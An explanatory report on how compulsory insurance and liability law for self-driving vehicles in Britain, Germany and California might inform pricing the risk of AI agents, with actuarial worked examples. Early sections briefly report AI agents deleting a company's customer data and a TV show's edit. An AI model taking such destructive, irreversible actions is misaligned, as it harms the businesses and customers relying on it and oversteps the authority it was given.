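# What compulsory insurance for automated vehicles reveals about pricing the risk of AI agents

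## How insurers price liability, and the question about AI agents

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a policyholder owes to other people, in return for a premium. If a motorist injures a cyclist and owes her medical costs and lost earnings, the motorist's insurer pays them up to the policy limit. First-party insurance, such as fire cover on a house, pays for the policyholder's own loss.

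Demand for liability cover depends on who the courts hold responsible. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that US courts decide most car collisions under negligence law, by asking whether the driver took reasonable care. Products liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness, comes up only when something was wrong with the vehicle. As software takes over the driving, Weil and colleagues expect courts to look less at the driver's care and more at the vehicle's design, which would shift more of the cost to manufacturers.

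A court judgment against a driver with no savings is worth little to the person he hit. The law forces drivers to buy insurance mainly to ensure that someone can pay for the harm they cause. Werner and Modlin's *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, notes that American states require "proof of financial responsibility" from vehicle owners, and that a motor policy is the easiest way to supply it.

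Several countries, including Britain, have extended compulsory insurance to self-driving vehicles and named a responsible entity, a company or person who must answer for how the automated system behaves. Some lawyers and economists would like to do the same for AI agents, partly because an insurer has to price the risk, and that price might also serve as a measurement of it. We don't yet know whether underwriting (deciding which risks to accept and on what terms) could produce such measurements for AI agents. The record of automated vehicles is the nearest evidence.

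### Automated vehicles and AI agents

An automated vehicle can drive itself for at least part of a journey without a human monitoring it. Suppose a driverless taxi misjudges the speed of an oncoming motorcycle, turns across its path and breaks the rider's leg. Someone owes the rider for the hospital bill, the lost wages and the damage to the motorcycle. Human drivers make the same mistake, and motor insurers know roughly what it costs.

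An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans, and acts through software tools with little or no human review of each step. Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type*, reported that in April 2026 an agent deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the AI model Claude Opus, among others, while much of the online commentary blamed Crane. The lost data is a first-party loss for PocketOS. If its customers sued over the consequences, that would be a liability claim, and fault would determine whose insurer paid.

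For an insurer's purposes, a system is an agent if it changes things outside itself. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, separates information risk, which comes from what a system tells people, from action risk, which comes from what it does. A chatbot that gives bad advice creates information risk, and one that can also move money or delete files adds action risk. The same model may be a modest risk when it drafts letters under supervision and a large one inside a payment system. Zhu therefore wants underwriters to ask what authority a firm has delegated to the system, which steps need human approval, and what the system can alter.

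Zhu's scale of autonomy runs from chatbots up to "cyber-physical" agents, which include automated vehicles. Vehicles and software agents are better kept apart in this comparison because they fail in different ways. Weil and colleagues distinguish three causes of harm: the system is not capable enough for the job, it pursues goals that conflict with the user's, or a user uses it to do harm. Software agents can cause harm in all three ways, but Weil and colleagues expect most harm from automated vehicles to come from a lack of capability, since passengers have few ways to instruct a car to do damage.

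### From claims to a premium

An insurer has to estimate what a policy will cost it, because it learns the actual cost only after selling the policy. Manufacturers usually know what a product cost to make before they sell it.

The estimate starts with an exposure unit, the unit of activity against which the insurer counts losses, such as a mile driven or a task completed. Frequency is the number of claims per exposure unit. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001) writes it as kC/E, where C is the number of claims, E is the number of exposure units, and k is a scale factor that keeps the result readable (a million, for claims per million miles). Severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the pure premium, the expected loss per exposure unit. The insurer then adds a loading for expenses, profit and uncertainty.

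Take an invented fleet that drives 5 million miles a year, with 3 claims per million miles and an average claim of $6,000:

- Expected claims: 5 × 3 = 15
- Expected losses: 15 × $6,000 = $90,000
- Pure premium: $90,000 / 5,000,000 miles = 1.8 cents a mile
- Premium, if 30% of it goes on expenses: $90,000 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ $128,600

The last step divides by 0.70 because the expenses are a share of the premium, not the losses. Adding 30% to $90,000 would give a premium of $117,000. After paying 30% of that in expenses, the insurer would have only $81,900 to meet $90,000 of claims. Werner and Modlin's general formula also adds fixed costs to the losses and subtracts a profit percentage from the 0.70.

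The choice of exposure unit matters more than the arithmetic. Werner and Modlin want a unit that varies in proportion to expected loss, that an insurer can verify cheaply, and that does not depart needlessly from industry custom. These aims conflict in personal motor insurance. Miles track crash risk better than car-years (one car insured for one year), but insurers have generally preferred car-years because motorists can misstate their mileage more easily than the number of cars they insure. Devices that record mileage are changing that, and some long-haul trucking insurers already charge by the mile.

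Insurers have no comparable custom for AI agents. They could count tasks, tool calls, hours of operation or the value of the transactions an agent handles, but each choice would rank the same agents differently. A count of tasks could also treat renaming a file the same as migrating a database.

### How policyholders affect the price

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A firm whose policy pays for every deleted database has less reason to keep backups. Insurers respond by making the policyholder bear part of each loss, requiring certain precautions as a condition of cover, and charging more after claims. Werner and Modlin use the term more narrowly, to describe motorists who understate their mileage to get a cheaper policy. An operator reporting its own agents' task counts would also be tempted to understate them.

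Adverse selection occurs when an insurer charges one price for unequal risks and ends up with the worse ones. Werner and Modlin illustrate it with two insurers that each start with 25,000 high-risk customers, who cost $230 each a year, and 25,000 low-risk customers, who cost $130 each. One insurer charges each group its own cost, and the other charges everybody $180. One customer in ten shops around at renewal and picks the cheaper offer. In the first year of switching, the single-price insurer has 27,500 high-risk and 22,500 low-risk customers and loses $250,000. It raises its price to $185, which drives away more low-risk customers. By the fifth year it charges $197.20 and is still losing money.

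Compulsory insurance stops careful customers from dropping cover, but they can still move to a competitor. If an insurer charges everyone the same price because it cannot tell well-run AI agents from badly run ones, a rival that can tell them apart can offer careful customers a lower price, leaving the first insurer with the riskier ones.

One remedy is experience rating, in which the insurer adjusts the average premium for the policyholder's class to reflect the policyholder's own record. In one of Werner and Modlin's examples, a business had losses about 24% above the expected level. The insurer gave that record a weight of 0.44 and raised the premium by 10.7%. Insurers give the record only partial weight because a bad year may be bad luck. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Individual Risk Rating* (2001), an adjustment should reflect a policyholder's experience "only to the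 extent that it is credible".

Experience rating usually uses two to five years of claims. That is reasonable for a trucking company whose drivers and routes change slowly. But if a developer replaces its software every few months, most of the record would come from versions no longer in use.

### How much data an estimate needs

Actuaries call the weight they give a policyholder's own record its credibility, Z, a number from 0 to 1. The estimate is Z times the policyholder's record plus (1 − Z) times other information, usually the class average. Mahler and Dean (2001) show in *Credibility* how the classical method sets Z.

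Assume that claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The variance of the count then equals its mean, so if an insurer expects n claims, the standard deviation is √n. As a share of the expected count, that is 1/√n. Now require a 90% chance that the observed frequency falls within 5% of the true one. On a normal curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so 1.645/√n has to equal 0.05, and n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims. A record of that size gets full credibility. For a smaller one,

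Z = √(claims / 1,082), capped at 1.

For the invented fleet, at 3 claims per million miles, the rule works out as follows:

| Claims | Miles driven | Credibility (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 million | 0.12 |
| 100 | 33 million | 0.30 |
| 271 | 90 million | 0.50 |
| 1,082 | 361 million | 1.00 |

If the average for similar fleets is 4 claims per million miles, one year's record lowers the estimate for this fleet only to about 3.9. At 5 million miles a year, the fleet would need 72 years of records to reach full credibility.

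The thresholds of 5% error and 90% confidence are conventions, as Mahler and Dean acknowledge. Allowing a 10% error cuts the requirement from 1,082 claims to 271, while keeping the 5% error and requiring 95% confidence raises it to 1,537. These figures apply only to claim frequency, and a pure premium also depends on claim size. If the standard deviation of claim size is twice the average, full credibility for the pure premium at the original thresholds takes 5,410 claims, or 1.8 billion of the fleet's miles.

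The other complication is that one cause can produce many claims at once. The variance of the claim count then exceeds its mean, and the number of claims required is multiplied by the ratio of variance to mean. A variance ten times the mean would require about 10,800 claims. This could matter a good deal for AI agents, since many products run on a few underlying models and, as Weil and colleagues warn, the failure of a single model could affect many applications at once.

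Some records contain no losses, and the credibility formula gives these a weight of zero. The rule of three can still give an upper limit on the loss rate. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n trials without an event, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations with no complications and tended to conclude from this that the operations were safe.

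An agent that completes 10,000 tasks without a loss has shown a loss rate below about 3 in 10,000. If a loss would cost $50,000, the pure premium could be anywhere from zero to $15 a task, which is too wide a range to set a price. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million tasks without a loss. The trials also have to be independent and resemble the work the agent will do, and 10,000 runs of one test exercise meet neither condition.

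### A test for a usable risk measurement

An insurer can quote a price without having measured anything. Werner and Modlin accept that an actuary at a new company, with no claims history, may take the expected loss from outside data or from judgment. Zhu points out that cyber insurers worked from scenarios and exposure assessments before they had long claims records, and expects agent insurance to develop the same way. Policies for AI agents are already on sale, but their existence does not settle whether anyone knows the risk. A usable measurement has to meet five conditions:

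1. It has a defined exposure unit, one that an outsider can count.
2. It has a baseline, the loss rate of the human or older system with which one compares the automated system, in the same unit. The driverless-taxi company Waymo can compare its claims with those of human drivers because both drive miles.
3. It rests on enough comparable losses. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. That loss and the one at PocketOS both involve deleted data, but an average of the two would predict neither.
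4. It has a known margin of error.
5. It still holds after the developer updates the system, or someone has shown how far the old record applies to the new version.

The invented fleet meets the first condition and could meet the second. The margin of error on its claim frequency is known but large, about 42% either way at 90% confidence, because the fleet has only 15 claims. That is far too few to meet the third condition, and a software update would make it unclear whether the fleet meets the fifth.

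Statutes and data rules can establish who pays and what an insurer may see. Claims records can supply loss rates, and crash reports and investigations can explain why crashes happen. Premiums can show what insurers charge and whether they charge less for greater safety. The market for agent insurance can show which risks insurers accept and on what terms. Experiments and models can test pricing methods under stated assumptions. Theory and legal argument can show where the comparison with vehicles should fail, but they cannot supply a loss rate.

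## What the statutes require: who pays and who answers for the driving

Britain has passed two Acts on automated vehicles. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* settles who compensates crash victims, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles which companies answer to the government for how the vehicle drives. Both are evidence of what Parliament intended, but only claims and crash records could show whether victims receive money sooner or manufacturers take more care. Britain has had little chance to collect those records. The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on an official list, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *Liability to Licensing* (February 2026) that the government had never published one.

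### Britain: the insurer pays first

If a car crashes while driving itself and the person in the front seat did nothing wrong, that person may owe the victim nothing. An ordinary motor policy would then not pay, and the victim would have to sue the manufacturer. According to the explanatory notes to the 2018 Act, British law on compulsory motor insurance has focused on compensating victims quickly and fairly. Section 2 of the Act preserves that aim for vehicles that drive themselves.

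Under section 2, the insurer is liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, and someone suffers damage as a result. The victim must show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the vehicle was defective. A vehicle that someone needs to monitor does not count as "driving itself".

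The insurer's duty now extends to the person who would otherwise have been driving. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, the Department for Transport compares two versions of the same crash. If the automated system was active and caused the crash, the person in the driving seat can claim compensation from the insurer for an injury. If the system was off and that person caused the crash, they pay an excess, lose any no-claims discount, and have no injury claim unless they bought extra cover. Insurers want access to the vehicle's records because a good deal of money can depend on who or what was driving at the moment of impact.

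Section 2 does not cover damage to the automated vehicle itself, to goods it carries for payment, or to property in the insured person's custody. Claims for damage to other property have the same ceiling as under ordinary compulsory insurance. The section sets no ceiling for death or injury, and an insurer cannot use its policy wording to reduce what it owes, except in the software cases described below.

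When a victim was partly to blame, British courts reduce damages for contributory negligence by comparing the victim's share of responsibility with the defendant's. An insurer plays no part in the driving, so section 6 of the 2018 Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. Section 3 sets a stricter rule for the person in charge of the vehicle. The insurer owes him nothing if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when that was not appropriate.

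The software exception, in section 4, lets the policy exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own injuries if the accident results directly from something he did or failed to do with the vehicle's software. It applies if he altered the software in a way the policy prohibits, or knew that someone had. It also applies if he failed to install an update that he knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. The insurer must still pay other victims, but it can then reclaim the money from him as far as the policy provides. For an insured person who is not the policyholder, such as a spouse, the rule on alterations applies only if she knew that the policy prohibited them.

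Section 2 does not fully cover uninsured vehicles. If the owner is a public body or the Crown and is exempt from the duty to insure, the owner pays in the insurer's place. Victims of other uninsured vehicles would turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured drivers. But the Department for Transport wrote that it was still working with the Bureau on how to compensate people hit by uninsured automated vehicles.

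### One collision, from victim to manufacturer

Suppose a privately owned car is driving itself while its owner, in the driving seat, watches a film. The car fails to recognise a cyclist and hits her, then strikes a barrier, breaking the owner's wrist. Her losses are £200,000 and his are £12,000. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the 2018 Act.

1. The cyclist claims against the car's insurer. She had no lights, and the court puts her share of the responsibility at 25%, so the insurer owes her £150,000.
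2. The owner claims £12,000 for his wrist from the same insurer. The damage to his car is a first-party loss, which he can recover only if he bought cover for it.
3. The insurer settles both claims, by court judgment, arbitration or an enforceable agreement. Its right to recover the money begins at that point.
4. Under section 5, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist or the owner is now under the same liability to the insurer. If the manufacturer was liable to both of them, the insurer can recover up to £162,000 from it.

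In the fourth step, the insurer must prove fault or a defect, which the victims did not have to do. Section 5 lets it sue a manufacturer only on a claim that the victim already had. The Department for Transport expects insurers to rely on negligence, or on product liability under the common law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The 1987 Act requires a defect, and it gives the producer a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed that defect. An insurer may struggle to show that failing to recognise an unlit cyclist at dusk was a defect. If its claim fails, the insurer bears the £162,000 itself and will try to recover it from motorists through premiums.

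The insurer cannot keep more than it paid out. If the cyclist had accepted £120,000 and the insurer then recovered £150,000 from the manufacturer on her claim, it would owe her the £30,000 difference. She can also still sue the manufacturer herself, since section 2 does not change anyone else's liability.

If the owner had ignored a safety-critical update and the crash resulted directly from that, the insurer would still have to pay the cyclist her £150,000. But the policy could deny the owner his £12,000 and let the insurer pursue him for the £150,000, which few private motorists could pay. The exception may still encourage owners to install updates, though no British claim has tested it.

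### Britain: who answers to the regulator

The 2024 Act starts with a different question, whether a vehicle should be allowed to drive itself. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", "safely" and "legally". Here too, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene. A statement of safety principles will set the standard of safety, and ministers must write it so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

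Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), the company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. A public register will record the company's name. Simmons & Simmons expect the ASDE to be the manufacturer or the software developer in most cases. This responsibility lasts for the vehicle's life, so a company cannot sell a car, stop updating its software and leave the owner to answer for how it drives.

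A vehicle that makes journeys with nobody in charge also needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator (NUICO). The ASDE is responsible for the driving, and the NUICO for detecting and dealing with problems on the journey, such as a breakdown, a fire or a passenger who falls ill. One company may hold both roles, and a firm that builds and runs its own driverless taxis probably would.

Both kinds of company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to carry out their duties under the regulations. The Department for Transport borrows the good repute requirement from the licensing of bus and lorry operators, where unspent convictions for serious or relevant offences count against an applicant. For an ASDE, good financial standing would mean having the money to update software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator's demands, and pay penalties and redress.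 The department suggests that a company might prove this with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or an insurance policy. Such a policy would protect the company's ability to meet its regulatory obligations, and would be separate from the motor policy that pays crash victims. The department has asked the industry for evidence on how it might work, including what manufacturers pay for cover against product recalls.

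If the car in the example had also run a red light, its owner would not have committed the offence. While the system is driving, he is a "user-in-charge", and section 47 protects him from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. He loses the protection if he fails to take over within the time allowed after a request to do so, or if he tampers with the equipment so that the system drives where it is not authorised to. He must also remain fit to drive.

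The red light would count instead as a "traffic infraction" by the vehicle, which means anything that would be an offence or attract a penalty charge if a person were in control. The government could then act against the ASDE in several ways:

- a compliance notice, which orders it to take steps to prevent similar infractions
- a redress notice, which orders it to put right or compensate for the loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance that road users suffered
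- a monetary penalty, up to a maximum that regulations will set and may tie to the company's turnover
- variation, suspension or withdrawal of the vehicle's authorisation

The ASDE does not face the first three sanctions if the infraction resulted wholly from a NUICO's failure to meet its own requirements. Suspension may be the most expensive sanction. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, and the government can suspend it on suspicion while it investigates, so a fault in one car could stop every car of that model from driving itself. Neither a motor policy nor the victim's claim under the 2018 Act covers the resulting loss.

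### Who has to buy the motor policy

The two Acts do not fully settle who must insure a driverless vehicle. Where a car has a user-in-charge, the Department for Transport makes the registered keeper responsible, as with an ordinary car, and a single policy has to cover both the human's driving and the system's. Where there is no user-in-charge, responsibility will depend on who owns the vehicle and on the licence conditions of the no-user-in-charge operator (NUICO). The department expects the NUICO to insure a fleet, but a private owner may have to insure a driverless car even though a NUICO oversees its journeys. Hogan Lovells, in *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation*, point out that this leaves the question of who insures the vehicle partly to licensing and contract.

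An insurer can measure the risk better when the buyer is a fleet operator, whose record covers many vehicles with the same software and a known mileage. A private owner's record is too small to be statistically reliable, and it is almost no guide to the owner's skill if the car does most of the driving. Insurers of private cars would do better to pool them by model and software version. Some policies may also have to cover remote staff, since the department expects them to intervene in some journeys.

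### What is in force in late 2026

Most of the 2024 Act has not taken effect. According to its explanatory notes, Part 7, on general matters, applied from the day the Act passed, and ministers choose when the rest takes effect. The table combines the official commencement record, as of June 2026, with the dates ministers have since announced.

| Provision | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 Act, Part 1 | Insurer's liability and recovery | In force since 21 April 2021, for listed vehicles only |
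| 2024 Act, Part 1 | Authorisation, ASDEs, NUICOs and sanctions | Awaiting regulations |
| 2024 Act, sections 46–54 | User-in-charge immunity and new driving offences | Not in force |
| 2024 Act, sections 55–56 | Tampering and unsuitable parts, extended to software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| 2024 Act, Part 3 | Policing and incident inspectors | Not in force |
| 2024 Act, section 78 | Use of terms such as "self-driving" in marketing | Restrictions apply from 7 January 2027 |
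| 2024 Act, Part 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026, except section 84 and parts of section 89 |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, adds section 93 to the list for 15 May. That section lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information about traffic restrictions.

The government therefore cannot yet appoint an ASDE, license a NUICO or fine either of them. It cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect, and both Houses of Parliament must vote on the first statement. Ministers opened a consultation on a draft in June and planned to close it on 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), gives late 2027 as the date for implementing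 the rest of the Act.

The pilot scheme allows companies to run vehicles without a safety driver before then, by combining older powers with the part of the new Act already in force. An applicant needs a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The vehicle must also be listed under the 2018 Act, so that section 2 applies to it. A service that carries passengers also needs a permit under Part 5 of the new Act. The operator must produce a motor policy that states the use and duration of the pilot and covers both third-party liability and the insurer's liability under section 2. An insurer must therefore accept the risk before the first journey, without any British claims on which to base the price.

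A permit specifies the area, the vehicles and the period, which Digital Policy Alert puts at a maximum of five years. It frees the service from taxi, private hire and bus licensing law. For a taxi-like service, the government needs the local licensing authority's consent, but the law treats the authority as having agreed if it does not reply within six weeks. The scheme began without section 84, which provides for compliance notices and fines for permit holders who break their conditions, but section 89 does allow permits to be suspended or withdrawn.

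London's first commercial service did not use this route. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. A photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over. A car that needs such a driver is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act, so claims from a crash would fall under ordinary motor insurance. Popa also found that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Insurers may learn more about Wayve's software from the London service, but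 its claims will not test section 2.

### Germany and California

Germany needed less new law, because its Road Traffic Act already made the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle on his own account, usually the one who registers it. If the vehicle's operation injures someone, the keeper owes compensation without proof of fault, whether a person or a computer was driving, unless the cause was force majeure. He must carry liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly against his insurer.

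Parliament did change two parts of this system. When it legalised driving without a human driver in defined operating areas in 2021, it required a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the driving system proposes. The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover that person too. Parliament also doubled the ceilings on strict liability for damage caused by an automated driving function, to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one event and €2 million for property. Lawmakers made the increase before anyone had a substantial claims record, so it probably reflects caution about an unfamiliar risk rather than a finding that automated vehicles do twice the harm.

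German law protects the person in the driving seat less than British law does. The keeper's strict liability generally does not cover someone who was helping to operate the vehicle, such as its driver, whereas section 2 of the British Act covers the person who has handed over control. German law also divides responsibility for safety instead of giving it to one company. The manufacturer must satisfy the federal vehicle authority that the system is safe, the keeper must maintain the vehicle, and the technical supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals for help.

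Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer to show that it could pay $5 million in damages before it receives a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. The manufacturer can show this with an insurance policy, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the manufacturer does not) or proof of self-insurance.

The condition guarantees a sum of money, but it does not require anyone to pay before liability is established. An injured person in California still has to prove a claim under ordinary liability law against the manufacturer, another driver or whoever else was at fault. The $5 million does not measure risk, because it is the same whether a company has ten cars or a thousand and whether its system is safe or dangerous. A company that insures itself buys no policy, so no underwriter has to assess its safety.

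Police in California write traffic tickets to human drivers, so they had nobody to cite when an empty car broke the rules. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and effective from 1 July 2026, lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Britain's traffic infraction serves a similar purpose, but its sanctions are broader and not yet in force.

### First payer, responsible entity and final bearer of cost

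The three legal systems differ in who pays the victim, who answers to the regulator, and who ultimately bears the cost. Discussions of compulsory insurance often treat these three functions as one.

| Function | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the victim first | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper's insurer | No special rule |
| Answers to the regulator | The ASDE, plus a NUICO if nobody is in charge (from late 2027) | The manufacturer, the keeper and the technical supervisor, each for separate duties | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
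| Bears the cost in the end | Whoever the insurer can recover from, otherwise the insurer | Whoever the insurer can recover from, otherwise the insurer | Whoever is liable under ordinary law |

A crash victim's claim is against the insurer. An ASDE does not owe the victim compensation merely because it is the ASDE, and the insurer needs a separate legal ground to recover from it. Regulation and compensation overlap mainly in redress notices, which the regulator can use to order an ASDE to pay road users directly. The regulator decides whether to issue a notice, and the victim has no right to one.

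Safety incentives depend mostly on who ultimately pays. If an insurer pays £162,000 for each crash like the invented one but recovers the full amount in only three cases out of ten, the manufacturer bears an average of £48,600 per crash and motor premiums cover the other £113,400. The owner who pays those premiums can install updates and choose a different car next time, but can't rewrite the software. If insurers set premiums by model, the cost may still reach the manufacturer indirectly, through lost sales. The statutes give insurers the right to recover, but we can't tell from them how often insurers will think a claim worth the legal fees.

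The same distinction applies to proposals for a responsible entity for AI agents. Naming a company to answer for an agent would not by itself decide who compensates the victim or whose premium rises afterwards. When one company builds, owns, operates and self-insures a fleet, as California permits, it answers for the driving, compensates victims and bears the full cost of its crashes. This gives it a direct financial reason to prevent crashes, but it pays no premium that outsiders could use to judge the risk.

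## What insurers are allowed to see: vehicle data in standards and consultations

The 2018 Act makes an insurer pay when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, but it gives the insurer no right to see the vehicle's records. After an ordinary crash, insurers rely heavily on what their policyholders tell them. The Department for Transport expects these accounts to be less useful for automated vehicles, because the person in the driving seat may not have been watching the road, and a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has no one inside. The vehicle's data could provide the missing information, but a manufacturer or operator usually controls it.

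Before Parliament passed the Act, the Association of British Insurers (ABI) wanted an internationally agreed set of core data from any crash involving a highly automated vehicle, including whether the vehicle was driving itself (Insurance Journal, 2016). Ten years later, insurers still have no general right to that data.

### What the vehicle records

Many cars already carry an event data recorder, which keeps a short record of speed, acceleration, braking and airbag deployment when a sharp deceleration triggers it. According to *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of responses to their proposals on self-driving vehicles, these recorders store nothing that would identify the vehicle or the time and place of the crash. They exist to help authorities study patterns across many crashes, so the Commissions ruled them out as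 a way to settle a claim. In the United States, by contrast, a federal framework lets insurers use event recorder data for claims, according to Bob Passmore of the trade association APCIA. He told S&P Global in 2022 that he wanted to extend the framework to automated vehicles.

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) separately records when the automated system was driving. It first appeared in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. The DSSAD stores the date and time whenever such a system starts driving, stops driving, asks the human to take over or detects a collision. It must have room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The regulation leaves each country to decide who may read the data and whether to keep it for longer.

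In late 2025 the UN's vehicle regulators were drafting guidelines for a wider range of automated vehicles. The Department for Transport expected these to require a timestamp when:

- the vehicle starts or stops driving itself
- a human brakes, accelerates or steers while the system is driving
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the vehicle detects a collision

The system would also store "time-series" data in a collision, covering sensor readings, the vehicle's movement, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the system requested. Timestamps can establish that a car was driving itself when it hit a cyclist. To recover its money from the manufacturer, the insurer also has to show what went wrong, which would probably require the time-series data. Even those data may not be enough if the car detected the cyclist but misclassified her. Reed Mobility, a consultancy, told the Commissions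 that investigators would need to know which objects the vehicle had detected, how it classified them and where it predicted they would go.

The vehicle also has to detect the crash. The Commissions warned that a DSSAD may miss "soft" collisions, for example with a motorcycle. The ABI's *Automated Vehicles* (2024), a set of principles for data sharing, opposes using airbag deployment as the trigger, because many collisions are too gentle to set one off. The ABI also wants vehicles to record near misses. An automated car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash between the cars behind it without being hit itself.

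### One crash, and why the timestamp matters

Suppose a car drifts sideways on a motorway one evening and clips a motorcyclist, who falls and breaks his collarbone. The car's owner hurts her neck as the car swerves back. She says that the car was driving itself. The motorcyclist thinks it happened at about a quarter to six, beside a particular overhead sign. The contact was too light for the car to detect, so its log for that part of the journey has only three entries:

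- 17:20:05, system starts driving
- 17:41:50, system asks the owner to take over
- 17:42:00, system stops driving

The motorcyclist's estimate of the time is too rough to show whether he crashed before or after 17:42, but he knows where he fell. If the log also gives a location for the last entry, it can show who was driving when the car passed him. The system was driving if that location is a mile beyond the sign, and the owner was driving if it is a mile short of it. This is why the Commissions wanted locations as well as times.

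| | The system was driving | The owner was driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the motorcyclist | The car's insurer | The car's insurer |
| What he has to prove | The car at least partly caused the accident | The owner was careless |
| The owner's neck injury | She can claim from the insurer | She has no claim without extra cover |
| Whom the insurer can pursue | The manufacturer or the ASDE, if legally liable | Normally nobody, unless another road user was also at fault |
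| Who may face punishment | The ASDE, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | The owner |

The same insurer pays the motorcyclist in both cases. The timestamp matters most to the owner and the manufacturer, but it also determines how hard the motorcyclist's case is to prove, and he cannot see the log. In its March 2026 response to the Department for Transport, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers asked for victims and their lawyers to have a statutory right to see the data. Under its proposal, if nobody disclosed the data, the law would treat the vehicle as having been driving itself.

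That presumption would help the motorcyclist, but it could penalise the insurer for the manufacturer's conduct. The insurer would have to pay under the 2018 Act even if the manufacturer had withheld the log from it too. The manufacturer would have a reason to release the log only if the presumption also applied when the insurer tried to recover the money.

### Recommendations 73 and 74

The Commissions made their final recommendations in January 2022. Recommendation 73 was that the authority approving a self-driving vehicle should require it to record the date, time and location whenever the system starts or stops driving, asks a human to take over, or detects a collision. The data would have to be kept for 39 months, because victims normally have three years to bring a personal injury claim and the other three months would allow time to retrieve the data for a last-minute claim. Recommendation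 74 was that anyone controlling the data should have a legal duty to disclose it to insurers where necessary to decide claims "fairly and accurately".

Respondents had mostly supported the proposals behind these recommendations. Of the 85 who answered the question on location, 67 agreed, and 63 of 80 backed a duty to disclose, but only 36 of 73 agreed with keeping the data for three years. The rest proposed periods from six months to 21 years, or no limit. Respondents chose whether to take part, and many were insurers, vehicle companies or their lawyers, so these counts are weak evidence of how widely either industry held a view.

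The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), which represents the car industry, called keeping data for three years "disproportionate" and warned of "huge additional costs". Huge costs are hard to believe for the timestamps, which need little storage. If 2,500 entries cover six months, 39 months would need about 16,250. Assuming 100 bytes each, they would take up 1.6 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. The department acknowledges that data holders would also have to pay for security and maintenance, but it describes each timestamp as a simple string of text.

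The objection is stronger for fuller records. Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, estimated that recording a megabyte for every minute of driving would produce about a terabyte per vehicle over three years, and thought this manageable. The estimate implies about 15 hours of driving a day, as a busy taxi might do. A private car that drove itself for an hour a day would produce about 66 gigabytes over the same period. Camera footage could take up far more space.

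A 39-month retention period may also be too short for the insurer's own claim against the manufacturer. Paul Erdunast, a barrister, pointed out that an insurer has two years after settling with the victim to bring that claim. If the motorcyclist sues 35 months after the crash and settles at 50 months, the insurer has until month 74, but the manufacturer could have deleted all the data at month 39. This would not affect an insurer that had already obtained the full sensor record, but one that had received only the timestamps might no longer be able to prove a defect. Claims by children can come even later, because their three years do not start until they turn 18, so the Motor Insurers' Bureau proposed keeping the data for 21 years.

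### What the government has decided

The government accepted the recommendations in August 2022, but the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not impose either rule. Section 14 lets ministers include data collection and sharing in the requirements for authorised vehicles and licensed operators. Section 88 lets permits for passenger services carry conditions on sharing information, including with insurers.

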